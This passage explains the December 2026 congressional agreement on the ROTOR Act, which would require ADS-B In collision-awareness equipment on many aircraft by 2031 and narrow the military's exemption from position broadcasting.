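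Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. It can give a more useful warning than TCAS, such as "traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending", but it does not tell the pilot how to manoeuvre. On 7 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act. Aircraft that must already broadcast their positions would also need ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable devices (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

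The agreement would also narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting. The Black Hawk was on a routine or proficiency flight, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) states that such flights would no longer qualify.

For the bill to become law, both chambers still have to pass the final text, which they expect to consider as part of a larger package at the end of the year, and the president has to sign it. The earlier House bill would have required aircraft with TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, but the agreement, as Walsh describes it, only directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X.
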